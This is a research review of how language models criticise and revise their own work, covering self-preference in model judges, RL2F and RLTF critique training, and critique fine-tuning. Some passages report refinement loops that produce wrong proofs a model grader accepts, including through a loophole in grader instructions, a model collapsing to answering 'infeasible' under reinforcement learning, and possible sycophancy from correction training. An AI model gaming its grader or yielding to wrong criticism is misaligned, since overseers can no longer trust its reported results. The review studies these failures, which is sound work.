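Some self-preference remained. On open-ended requests it was about zero for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, but rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. One model family on one test is weak evidence of a trend, but it suggests that the problem need not disappear as models improve. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds some remaining self-preference when judges mark answers against a list of criteria. One suspected cause is familiarity, because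 a model's own text is highly predictable to it. But even among the most predictable outputs, judges favoured their own on programming tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means equal treatment), compared with only 1.03 on health questions. The bias was stronger where a judge identified the output as its own.

Hiding who wrote an answer can at best help a model catch the errors it misses only because the answer is its own. It does not help a model that cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one.

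### Errors the critic could not have repaired

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, examined whether a model fails as a writer and as a judge on the same questions. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into answers to 500 difficult user requests, such as reversing a cause and its effect, or dropping a condition from a database command so that it deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty answers, with and without simulated user feedback.

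Gemini inserted all the errors itself, working from the correct version. In a new conversation, without that version or any feedback, it repaired 86.3% of them. Feedback that explained the solution raised its success rate to 95.6%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the feedback to Qwen revealed. Qwen repaired 49.2% of the errors by itself, 59.5% when told only that there was a problem, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. About a third of the improvement came from being told that there was a problem, and nearly half came from being told the fix, which a critic must know to provide.

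They then had Gemini judge pairs of revisions by Qwen, one that fixed the error and one that did not. Gemini chose the better revision 87.7% of the time for errors it could repair without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors where it had needed feedback. Both revisions were Qwen's, so Gemini could not have been favouring its own writing, and was instead worse at judging errors that it could not repair without feedback.

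Some of these errors may be hard for any model, so the 15.5-point gap does not show that they were peculiar to Gemini. Comparing judges is more informative. Qwen chose correctly between its own revisions in 67.6% of cases, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly between Qwen's revisions in about 81%. On pairs written by Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct in 54.6% of cases and Flash itself in 54.4%. A second critic helped when it had abilities the writer lacked, but added almost nothing when it was a closely related model with much the same limits.

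Other models judged which revisions had worked. Human checks agreed well with their verdicts on the inserted errors, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For complaints taken from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. The judge chose the repaired answer in 34% to 54% of those cases, but these labels are too unreliable to support much of a conclusion.

### Refinement towards plausible wrong answers

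A refinement loop can make a shared error harder to see. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), an early study of six model families, found that models overrated their own work and that refinement amplified this bias. Refinement made the text more fluent, but did not necessarily improve the translations or cover more of the required concepts. Larger models were less prone to the bias, and outside feedback reduced it.

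Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, describe the same kind of failure in stronger models writing olympiad proofs. When one copy of a model revises a proof to pass another copy's grading, the process sometimes settles on a wrong proof that the grader rates as basically correct. They call this a "cognitive well" and suspect that revision itself causes it, because each round removes whatever the grader flagged until only flaws it cannot detect remain.

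Dang and colleagues' most dramatic example comes from an evaluation of a 2025 pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang. On 28 of 30 problems, the pipeline produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks in five separate calls. A grader with a reference solution found most of these proofs completely wrong. Blind spots shared by the prover and grader may explain less of this result than they seem to, because Dang and colleagues traced it to a loophole in the grader's instructions. In their own run, they found only one false acceptance, which the grader passed five times in a row even though the model had openly admitted in the text that it had no complete solution.

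Their remedy is to test claims separately from the proofs that rely on them. When the proofs stall, the model extracts unproven claims they depend on. It then asks fresh copies of itself to prove each claim and, separately, its negation. These copies never see the original proof, so a persuasive argument can't hide a false step from them. The pipeline keeps a claim if its proof passes the grader and the proof of its negation does not. If only the negation passes, the pipeline includes that result in the next round of proof-writing, which gives the model reason to abandon the idea. If both pass or both fail, the claim stays unresolved.

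With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full method scored 55% on the 30 problems. Without the extracted claims it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as many tokens on each problem as the full method used on its hardest one. A grader with reference solutions did the scoring. The gap is unlikely to be luck, even with so few problems, because ten repeated runs with a cheaper Gemini model imply a standard deviation of about five points.

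Dang and colleagues also made the grader deliberately strict. On a separate set of 1,000 proofs, it accepted 17.2% of the bad ones and rejected 26.1% of the good ones. When they gave it three of the pipeline's own attempts at the same problem, its grades matched human grades more closely, but it accepted 26.9% of the bad proofs and the pipeline performed worse. Rejecting a good proof does less harm here than in ordinary self-correction, because the proof stays in memory and the pipeline only has to make another attempt.

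The method does not need an outside verifier when it is in use, so a model can find some of the errors it shares with its critic. To do so, it must be able to state the faulty step separately and prove or refute it. Neither the new procedure nor the old one would catch a false belief that the model holds in every context.

### From criticising others to criticising oneself

A model can therefore be good at criticising others' work and still be bad at criticising its own. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, would seem excellent at finding the school mathematics errors that GPT-4.1 inserted but hopeless at finding its own. If training on critiques of other people's errors only makes a model better at criticising others' work, its scores as a critic can rise without its own answers improving.

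Getting a model to start checking its own text seems fairly easy, given how much Tsui achieved with about five thousand examples. Teaching it to recognise mistakes that it finds convincing is harder, and the training has to contain such mistakes. This is a reason to train on critiques of the model's own attempts, written by a teacher that knows something the model does not. A fair test would mix the model's own right and wrong answers, with no sign of which are which.

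## A student trained to predict its teacher's critiques

Klissarov and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a model can learn to critique itself from a better-informed teacher's critiques. The first part of their method, Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback (RL2F), trains a student model to make better use of a teacher's hints, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The second part trains the student to predict those hints so that it can later write its own, but the only evidence for this part is a single chart.

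### How the training works

The teacher and the student are the same model with different prompts. The teacher's prompt contains information the student doesn't see, such as the reference solution or unit test results. Klissarov and colleagues argue that this difference is enough to produce useful feedback, so the teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model.

In each training dialogue, the student answers a problem and an external verifier checks the answer. If the answer is right, the student receives a reward of 1 and the dialogue ends. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the conversation and the privileged information, then writes a hint that it has been instructed not to let give the answer away. The student tries again with the hint in its prompt. If it hasn't answered correctly when the turns run out, the reward is 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the student's turns in successful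 dialogues more probable.

*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, gives more detail on a smaller model. Social meta-learning is a term from child psychology for learning how to learn from other people. The student goes through eight dialogues on each problem, and each dialogue's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two dialogues earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the successes get weights of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, ignoring a discount that makes late successes worth less. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the student learns nothing from the problem. Hints therefore help during training by letting the student sometimes solve problems it would never solve alone.

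If the teacher gave the answer away, the student would be rewarded for copying it. Klissarov and colleagues checked for this in dialogues with off-the-shelf Gemini and GPT models, using a string search and a language-model judge, and flagged 0.3% of cases on average. They looked for hints that revealed the solution, so the check could miss hints that gave away only part of it.

### A dialogue about a differential equation

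One of the paper's worked examples comes from HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems. The function u(x, t) satisfies

∂u/∂t + u² ∂u/∂x = ∂²u/∂x² − 1/(x − t)²

and the task is to find how u behaves as x − t grows large. The student is Gemini 2.5 Flash after RL2F training. It assumes that u depends only on ξ = x − t, which leaves an ordinary differential equation, and answers −1/ξ. The teacher replies that the student was wrong to conclude from the constant of integration that the solution must tend to zero. The student then looks for solutions with a non-zero limit and answers (√5 − 1)/2, which is also wrong. The teacher's second hint is that the student has assumed the form a + b/ξ, which fits some solutions but not others. On its third attempt the student answers 1 + 1/√ξ, and the verifier accepts it.

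Integrating the equation once shows why the second hint was so useful. A solution that approaches a limit a usually has the form a + b/ξ, with b = 1/(a² − 1). For a = 0 this gives −1/ξ, the student's first answer. For a = 1, b is undefined, and the correction shrinks like 1/√ξ instead. The hint pointed towards this case, the one kind of solution the student had overlooked. It may also have revealed the first term of the accepted answer, which is 1, because the student's third attempt describes the hint as a request to reconsider the possibility that u tends to 1.

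Without RL2F training, the same model answered −1/ξ three times. After the first hint it reviewed its reasoning and kept its answer, and by the third turn it repeated the answer without any reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a possible lack of in-context plasticity. In reinforcement learning, plasticity is a network's ability to change its predictions in response to new information, and researchers usually study it through changes to the weights. Here the term refers to a model's ability to adapt within one conversation, while its weights stay fixed.

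The two models received different hints, so the comparison is not clean. The second hint to the untrained model suggested adding a small correction to its answer, which would have left the wrong leading term in place. There was also some justification for the untrained model's answer, since −1/ξ is the correct leading behaviour for solutions that decay to zero. The paper prints the question in shortened form, so a condition that rules these solutions out may be missing. Klissarov and colleagues present three such pairs of dialogues but don't count how often either model repeats itself.

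Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that using feedback is a separate ability in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*. They ran the same kind of dialogue with 13 open-weight models, without training them. On olympiad-level mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B solved about 55% of the problems at the first attempt and 69.7% by the tenth, with the teacher that suited it best. Gemma 4 31B started at about 42% but reached 72.9%.

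### Gains with a teacher, and in games without one

Klissarov and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 12B, a model that doesn't produce a long chain of thought, on olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They compared RL2F with training the model to imitate written solutions and with single-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model gets one attempt and no hints. All three methods improved the model's first answers by similar amounts. With a teacher present, the RL2F model's lead over the other two grew with each turn.

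Cook and colleagues tested whether the difference arose because a dialogue of several turns uses more computation in training than a single answer. They gave the single-turn method 32 answers per problem instead of eight, and it did about as well as the multi-turn method on the first turn but fell behind in later turns. They repeated each training run with three random seeds. Their students trained on at most four turns but kept improving for up to ten. A stronger teacher helped at test time but made little difference during training, which supports the claim that the teacher needs better information rather than greater ability.

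In the larger experiment, Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, on a private set of mathematics problems. With a teacher's help, it nearly matched the bigger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. They then tested it on tasks outside mathematics, three with a teacher and ten without.

| Task | Teacher present | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single-turn RL | RL2F |
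|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | yes | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces (programming) | yes | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | yes | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Code editing | no | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 |
| Circuit decoding | no | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 |
| Eliciting user preferences | no | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 |
| Maze navigation | no | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 |
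| Movie recommendations | no | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | no | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 |
| Poker | no | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 |
| Twenty questions | no | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 |
| Word chaining | no | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 |
| Wordle | no | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 |

With a teacher, the average rose from 31.93 to 38.86, while single-turn training left it at 31.86. Linguini accounts for two thirds of the gain, and the other two tasks improved by three to four points each.

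Klissarov and colleagues report average scores of 51.65 for RL2F and 46.92 for the original model on the ten tasks without a teacher. The plain averages of the ten scores are 53.54 and 48.77, so the published figures must contain an error or an unexplained weighting, but the gap is nearly the same. Mazes and word grouping account for about two thirds of the gap, and the other eight tasks gained two points on average. RL2F made the model worse at code editing and slightly worse at word chaining, and single-turn training did better than RL2F on circuit decoding. Klissarov and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be noise.

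These results are good evidence that practice with a teacher on mathematics helps a model respond to new information in other settings. Cook and colleagues found the same with mathematics problems whose statements arrive in pieces over several turns. Their student's accuracy on these problems rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after single-turn training. But in all these tests the new information still comes from outside the model, such as the coloured letters after each Wordle guess or the walls of a maze.

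### Predicting the critiques

In the second part of the method, the student trains on the teacher's turns as well as its own. It learns to predict the teacher's critique of each failed attempt from the conversation alone, without the solution that the teacher could see. Klissarov and colleagues liken this to learning a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action, with the teacher as the environment. After training, the same model answers, criticises its answer without any privileged information, and tries again.

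*Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson, 2024) describes an earlier method that trained Llama models to respond to criticism but not to produce it. The method rewarded the models for meeting requirements that an automated critic could check, such as the number of words in a sentence. After each failure, the critic told the model what was wrong, but the model was trained only on its own messages.

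Klissarov and colleagues give no formula for the prediction step, but the usual way of training a model to predict text has a known optimum. Let o be the conversation so far, k the privileged information and c a critique. If the teacher writes c with probability T(c | o, k), the best prediction that the student can make from the conversation alone is

S(c | o) = Σ P(k | o) · T(c | o, k)

where the sum runs over every possible k. In words, the student should average the critiques that the teacher would write for each possible solution, weighted by how likely that solution is given the conversation.

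A mathematics problem usually determines its solution, so a sufficiently able student could work out k, the information given only to the teacher, and reproduce the teacher's critique. A less able student would learn which mistakes are common in similar attempts, which is still useful. But sometimes the conversation does not determine k, for example when a hidden unit test checks a requirement not stated in the problem. The student can then only guess, though it has learned to write in the tone of a teacher who knew the answer.

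Cook and colleagues use privileged information in a similar way to teach a model to ask questions. When the student answers wrongly, they sometimes show it the solution and have it write a question that would have been useful. They then train it to ask such questions without seeing the solution. After this and further reinforcement learning, the model was over five times more likely to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete. The method is less risky for questions than for critiques, because a teacher or user answers the question and a poor question wastes only a turn, whereas nobody corrects a poor critique when a model criticises itself.

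The training dialogues also contain no accepting critiques, because the teacher writes a critique only after the verifier has rejected an answer. Unless Klissarov and colleagues added examples that they don't describe, the student learns to explain what is wrong on the assumption that something is, and gets no practice judging whether an answer is right. Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy, its critic objects to every answer, and a round of revision fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 20% of the right ones. Accuracy falls to 56% if every answer is revised, but rises to 68% if a verifier stops the loop at each right answer.

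### The claim to beat a privileged teacher

Klissarov and colleagues report that this training significantly improved the model's ability to correct itself, and that learning to predict the critiques was key to the improvement. They also report the surprising result that the self-taught model did better with its own critiques than an agent did with a teacher who could see the privileged information. They attribute this to the teacher's signal during training, which they say prevents the degenerate loops that biased self-feedback often causes.

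The chart's caption and the text about it omit the model, the task, the measure and any numbers. It is also unclear whether the agent with the privileged teacher had learned to predict critiques. If it had not, the comparison changes both who writes the feedback and how the student was trained.

The result is less surprising given that a teacher with the solution is not the best possible source of help. The teacher must not reveal the answer, and it may steer the student towards the reference solution's method when the student's own method would also have worked. It can also give bad advice, as the untrained model's second hint on the differential equation shows.

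The student may also have learned mathematics from the critiques. Each critique describes an error in light of a correct solution, so a model that learns to predict thousands of them also learns some of what those solutions contain. This could improve its answers even if its self-critiques were worthless. Comparing first answers before and after training would show how much of the gain came this way, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report it for the self-taught model.

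The paper's tests with a teacher measure cumulative accuracy, which counts a problem as solved once any turn has produced the right answer. If the self-critique test used the same measure, it had oracle stopping, which means it was scored as if the loop stopped at the first correct answer. Plain resampling would then have raised the score, and the harm done by a critic that objects to everything, including correct answers, would not have shown up.

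If both models had the same number of turns, resampling alone cannot explain why the self-taught model beat the one with a teacher, unless the self-taught model's attempts were more varied. They might have been if, for instance, the teacher kept its student on one line of argument. Klissarov and colleagues describe no control in which the model retries without a critique.

The two follow-ups don't settle the question. Cook and colleagues are mostly members of the original team, and they did not test critique prediction or self-teaching. Cupiał and colleagues are independent and ran the missing control, but they did not train any models.

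### Retrying without a critique

Cupiał and colleagues gave each model up to ten attempts at a problem under three conditions. In the first, the prompt only told the model to correct its previous solution. In the second, the model also received its own critique of that solution. In the third, another model could write the critique, and the score is for whichever of the 13 teachers worked best for that student. In every condition, a verifier stopped the attempts at the first correct answer. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved by the tenth attempt.

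| Task | Retry only | Own critique | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Codeforces | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguini | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

On Omni-MATH, retrying alone raised accuracy by 20.7 points on average, and adding the model's own critique to each retry raised the final score by another 4.7 points. One might have expected more from self-critique because, as Cupiał and colleagues explain in their ICML abstract, a model that can't solve a problem may still be able to diagnose its failed attempt.

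The Codeforces and ARC-AGI results probably overstate the benefit of self-critique. On Codeforces, the critic saw the results of running the code, and on ARC-AGI it saw a report on how the answer differed from the hidden solution. The models that only retried saw neither. About four of the nearly nine points of average gain on ARC-AGI also came from one model, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 74.8% with its own critiques and 21.5% without. Most of that gap existed before any critique, since the model solved about 53% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the self-critique run and about 11% in the other. Something other than the lack of feedback must have gone wrong in the second run. On Omni-MATH and Linguini, where the critic had only the problem and the attempt, self-critique added 4.7 and 0.6 points.

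These averages combine very different results across models. On Omni-MATH, self-critique beat retrying for six models, did worse for six and made no difference for one. Qwen3.5-9B went from 34.4% with retries to 62.9% with its own critiques, while GPT-OSS-120B went from 67.8% to 61.5%. Some of the benefit may come from moving away from the previous answer, which is still in the model's prompt when it retries. A fresh attempt without the old answer in the prompt might achieve the same, but the experiment didn't test this.

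Cupiał and colleagues also measured how much privileged information helps a teacher, using four Gemma 4 models in every combination of teacher and student. They averaged the accuracies reached after each of the ten attempts. On Omni-MATH, this average rose only from 42.8% to 47.5% when the teacher knew the final answer, and to 47.1% when it had the full solution. On Linguini, it rose from 15.1% to 33.1%. At most 5% of the teachers' replies leaked the solution, so leaks can't explain most of the gain on Linguini.

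How plausible the claim about the self-taught model is therefore depends on the task. If the chart shows results in mathematics, seeing the answer may have given the privileged teacher only a small advantage, which a modest improvement in the student could have overcome. On language puzzles, where seeing the answer helps the teacher a great deal, the same result would be remarkable.

Cupiał and colleagues found that differences between students explained at least 80% of the variation in how much accuracy improved, while differences between teachers explained at most 13%. Their students ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, so some of the variation between students is due to comparing very weak models with fairly strong ones. The finding still suggests that training the student to use feedback, as the first part of RL2F does, addresses the larger obstacle.

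### Learning to give way

RL2F rewards the student if any of its answers is right, and during training the student receives critiques only after wrong answers. Changing its answer after a critique therefore never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The student can earn more reward by learning to understand the hints in a critique, or by learning to try something different after any critique.

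To test how much the content of the feedback mattered in their version, Bezalel and colleagues replaced the detailed messages, in both training and testing, with a bare statement that the output was incorrect and a request to try again. On a task of writing text of a set length, the Llama-2 model trained this way did considerably worse than one trained with detailed messages, but considerably better than an untrained model that received the same bare statement. So such training partly teaches a model to make good use of another attempt. Their scores, too, count the best of ten or twenty attempts.

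Klissarov and colleagues ask whether a model trained to accept correction might become sycophantic, going along with users even when they are wrong. They call for further study but report no test of this. A simple test would be to criticise the model's correct answers before and after training, and compare how many it abandons.

The same worry applies when the model criticises itself. If the critic has learned to always find a mistake and the writer has learned to accept the criticism, only the verifier keeps the model from abandoning a correct answer. In the published experiments, an automatic verifier was always available during training. Klissarov and colleagues chose tasks that could be checked automatically to avoid disputes over what counts as an improvement. Cook and colleagues leave subjective, open-ended tasks to future work, although these are the tasks where a model would most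 need to judge for itself when to stop revising.

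## Learning from written feedback that is absent at use

Most of the evidence for RL2F comes from tests in which the model still receives feedback while it works. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting called reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), in which a model receives written critiques during training but must answer without them afterwards.

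The two methods also use different teachers. RL2F used the student's own model with the reference solution in its prompt, while RLTF uses Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the learner, Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. For puzzles and mathematics, the RLTF critic sees the problem and the learner's answer but no reference solution, so its advantage is greater ability rather than extra information. Its critiques should be easier to learn from because they never depend on a fact hidden from the learner. But a critic without the solution can be wrong, and Song and colleagues don't report how often this one is.

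### Two ways to train on a critique

The learner gives a first answer y₀ to a problem x. The critic writes a critique c of under 200 words, ending with a verdict. The learner then reads x, y₀ and c and writes a revised answer y₁. Both answers get a reward R, which comes from an external verifier for puzzles and mathematics and from a model's judgement for stories. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers rewards the learner for revising well after a critique, but learning to do that does not necessarily improve its first answer.

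The first method, self-distillation, trains the learner to give the revised answer straight away. To make this possible, the revision prompt asks for a fresh solution that mentions neither the earlier attempt nor the critique. The learner goes through eight dialogues per problem, and each revised answer gets the weight

A = R(y₁) − (average reward of the eight first answers)

Training then moves the model's parameters along A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x), where π(y₁ | x) is the probability the model gives the revised answer when it sees only the problem. If A is positive, that probability rises.

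The usual choice would be to subtract the average reward of the revised answers. But when all eight revisions succeed, that makes every weight zero, and the learner learns nothing from them even though the critic helped it solve the problem. If revisions succeed 90% of the time, this happens in about 43% of groups. Subtracting the average reward of the first answers avoids this problem when some first answers were wrong. For example, if one first answer in eight was right and all eight revisions are right, every revision gets a weight of 7/8.

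Song and colleagues also leave out a correction needed for training to follow the exact gradient of first-answer accuracy. The learner wrote y₁ after seeing a critique, so its probability of writing the same text from the problem alone may be very different. On AIME problems, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 142, which corresponds to a ratio of more than 10⁶⁰. Correcting for such ratios made training unstable, and training without the correction worked better in their comparisons.

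The second method, feedback modelling, keeps the ordinary reward objective and adds a penalty for failing to predict the critic. Training maximises

(expected reward over both answers) − λ · (expected value of −log π(c | x, y))

where y is the answer under criticism and λ, set to 0.2, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the learner, asked to criticise y, would have given a high probability to what the critic actually wrote. Afterwards the learner can simply answer, or it can write its own critique and revise.

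### Why a critique can teach more than a rare success

With a right-or-wrong reward, a learner that almost always fails receives very little information. Let ε be its success rate, and let g be the amount by which one attempt would push the weights in some chosen direction. The reward multiplies g by 1 for a success and by 0 for a failure, so the average push is ε · E[g | success]. Its typical size from one attempt to the next, the root mean square, is √(ε · E[g² | success]). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

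√ε · |E[g | success]| / √E[g² | success] ≤ √ε

Averaging over N attempts improves this ratio by a factor of √N, so estimating even one direction reliably takes on the order of 1/ε attempts. A learner that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts, whereas a critique describes what went wrong in each failed attempt.

In practice, training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so failed attempts also contribute to learning, but only in groups that contain a success. If all problems were equally hard, a model with a 0.1% success rate would fail all eight attempts in more than 99% of groups. At a success rate of 37.6%, which was Llama's starting accuracy on the competition problems of MATH500, this would happen in about 2% of groups.

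Song and colleagues' second argument is that even successful attempts may change the weights in only a few directions, and that predicting critiques can supply others. Their theorem assumes that critiques vary enough to do this, and it proves that the model's internal representation changes, but not that its answers improve. The assumptions don't require the critiques to have anything to do with correctness, so predicting irrelevant but varied text could also satisfy them. The 1/ε argument is more useful because it predicts that critiques will help most where success is rare.

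### Scores on the first attempt

The table covers only first answers, produced without critique at the time of use. Scores are percentages, except on the two writing tests, which a model scores from 1 to 10. The names in brackets are the mathematics training datasets.

| Test | Before training | RL on one answer | RL on both answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
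| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
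| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On Knights and Knaves, where the task is to work out who is lying, both methods more than doubled the score of ordinary reinforcement learning. Each puzzle test has 200 problems, so chance can't explain gaps of over 40 points. The gains over reinforcement learning on a single answer were between 2.2 and 7.8 points on MATH500, and less than one question out of thirty on AIME.

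Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training problems resemble the test problems. The same program generates the training and test puzzles for Knights and Knaves, and LitBench supplies both the training and test stories. The mathematics tests, however, come from different collections than the training problems.

The rarity of success probably also matters. Llama started below 6% on all three puzzles, and the 1/ε argument predicts the most benefit when success is rare. On Shortest Path, which asks for a route through a grid, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. Its 38.5% score may therefore be little more than the share of grids that have no route, which would also explain why training on both answers gave an almost identical 38.4%. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because success on AIME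 was also rare and the gains there were tiny.

On Binary Matrix, a task that asks for each cell's distance to the nearest zero, reinforcement learning on both answers raised first-answer accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for training on one answer. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came without either of the paper's new methods. The result is an exception to one of the paper's main claims, that training on both answers does little to improve the first (Song and colleagues).

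The LitBench result needs particular caution because much of the score seems to depend on finding out which writing the judge scores highly. Feedback Descent, an earlier method that uses feedback to rewrite the prompt without changing the weights, scored 8.25 there after 20 training examples. On WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing besides stories, Feedback Descent scored below the untrained model and the gains from RLTF were much smaller.

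### Critiques that contain the answer

RL2F's teacher had instructions not to reveal the answer. The prompt for RLTF's critic has no such rule, and two of the three worked critiques in the RLTF paper contain the solution. In a Shortest Path example, the learner claims that no route exists, and the critic lists every cell of a valid one. In a mathematics example, the learner adds 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly, and the critic gives the correct total, 56,841, which is the answer to the problem.

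Self-distillation may therefore be partly teaching the larger model's solutions, rewritten by the learner. A critic that can solve the problem could also have written a full demonstration, although Song and colleagues present text feedback as easier to obtain than one. They don't compare their methods with training Llama to imitate Qwen's solutions, so it is unclear how much the critique format contributes.

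In the third example, from Knights and Knaves, the learner revises its answer correctly even though the critique does not contain the solution. Each of five people is either a sage, who always tells the truth, or a fool, who always lies. Lucas denies that Avery and Emily are both sages, and Avery says Lucas is a sage. If Lucas were lying, Avery would be a sage, so Lucas would have to be a sage too, which is a contradiction. Lucas and Avery are therefore sages, and Emily must be a fool. The learner first answers that everyone except Elizabeth is a sage. The critic objects to its treatment of Sebastian, among other things, and suggests testing assumptions for contradictions. The learner then correctly changes Sebastian and Emily to fools. But in its 14 written steps, it says it will test for contradictions and never does, so the steps don't explain how it reached the answer, and luck may have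 played a part. Because the reward depends only on the answer, self-distillation would still train the learner towards this text.

### How much the words matter

Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critique matters by replacing it with a single sentence saying whether the learner's answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. With reinforcement learning on both answers, the full critique also worked better than the single sentence, except for first answers on Knights and Knaves, where the two gave similar results.

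Wang et al. find in *Text2Grad* that learning from critiques works better than learning from a single score on summarisation, programming and question answering. Their method links each critique to the words it is about, trains a reward model to score those passages separately, and rewards the learner passage by passage. Much of a critique's value may therefore lie in showing where an answer went wrong. Tayal and colleagues order such methods by how much of the critique reaches the learner, from the full text down to one number.

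Detailed feedback isn't always necessary, however. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) uses only right-or-wrong rewards as outside feedback. The model first trains to revise its own answers, then to match, token by token, the probabilities it would give as a reviser that can see the finished answer. This method had the highest average score on mathematics and programming among those compared, 60.3% for Qwen3-4B and 51.5% for Olmo-3-7B. Right-or-wrong feedback may be enough for a model that has learned to work out what was wrong. Song and colleagues' control gave Llama this kind of feedback without separately training it to revise.

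### Can the learner replace its critic?

A learner that had fully absorbed its critic's knowledge would gain nothing more from the critic's help. Song and colleagues report second answers, written after a critique from Qwen, which allow a rough check. On Knights and Knaves, the feedback-modelling learner went from 88.0% to 91.0% with the critic's help. On MATH500 (after DAPO training) it went from 56.7% to 77.1%, a gain of 20.4 points. Before any training, the critic had added 20.7 points. The learner became better at mathematics, but the critic was worth as much to it as before. (Dialogues normally ended at a right answer, so these second scores may include the benefit of oracle stopping.)

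The more direct test removes the critic and lets the learner criticise itself for up to five rounds. Song and colleagues compare feedback modelling, which trains the learner to predict critiques, with an alternative that has the learner write its own critiques during training and rewards each one that leads to a correct revision. In mathematics, learners trained with and without this reward improved by similar amounts over the rounds. Adding critique prediction produced a significantly larger improvement. The project page for *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* presents this as evidence that predicting critiques "transfers to better self-improvement capabilities".

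The reward alone may have done so little partly because it depends on rare successes. If the learner seldom finds its error, few of its critiques lead to a right answer, and those that do may do so because of a lucky second attempt. Critique prediction gives the learner an example critique for every answer.

This is better evidence of transfer than the single chart for RL2F because it covers two named tasks and includes a comparison without critique prediction. Training dialogues also continued after right answers, so they included critiques that accepted an answer, and the learner lost reward if a revision made a right answer wrong. This reduces the risk, present in RL2F, of training a model to criticize every answer. The published procedure also returns the last answer without consulting an answer key, so if a later round changes a right answer to a wrong one, the result should count as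 wrong.

Song and colleagues plot these results but don't print the scores. They have no control in which the learner retries without a critique, and they don't measure how often the learner's verdicts are right. A larger gain over the rounds could therefore come from better verdicts, better explanations or better use of another attempt. Critique prediction made the gains larger but did not make them last for more rounds. They still levelled off within the five rounds, as one would expect if the learner soon runs out of errors it can recognise.

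### Critique training that improved answers but not self-critique

An earlier experiment found that learning to criticise can improve a model's answers even if it never uses a critique. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o criticise unreliable answers to 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. They then trained models of 7 billion parameters to write the critique c when shown the question x and the answer y, by maximising log P(c | x, y). The training used no reward or revision. At test time the models only answered new questions.

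The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The two imitation columns come from models trained on the same number of examples, one on GPT-4o's own answers and the other on existing answers that GPT-4o had judged correct.

| Model | Before training | Imitating GPT-4o's answers | Imitating approved answers | Critique training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 21.8 | 27.5 |
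| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 36.8 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 40.4 | 57.1 |

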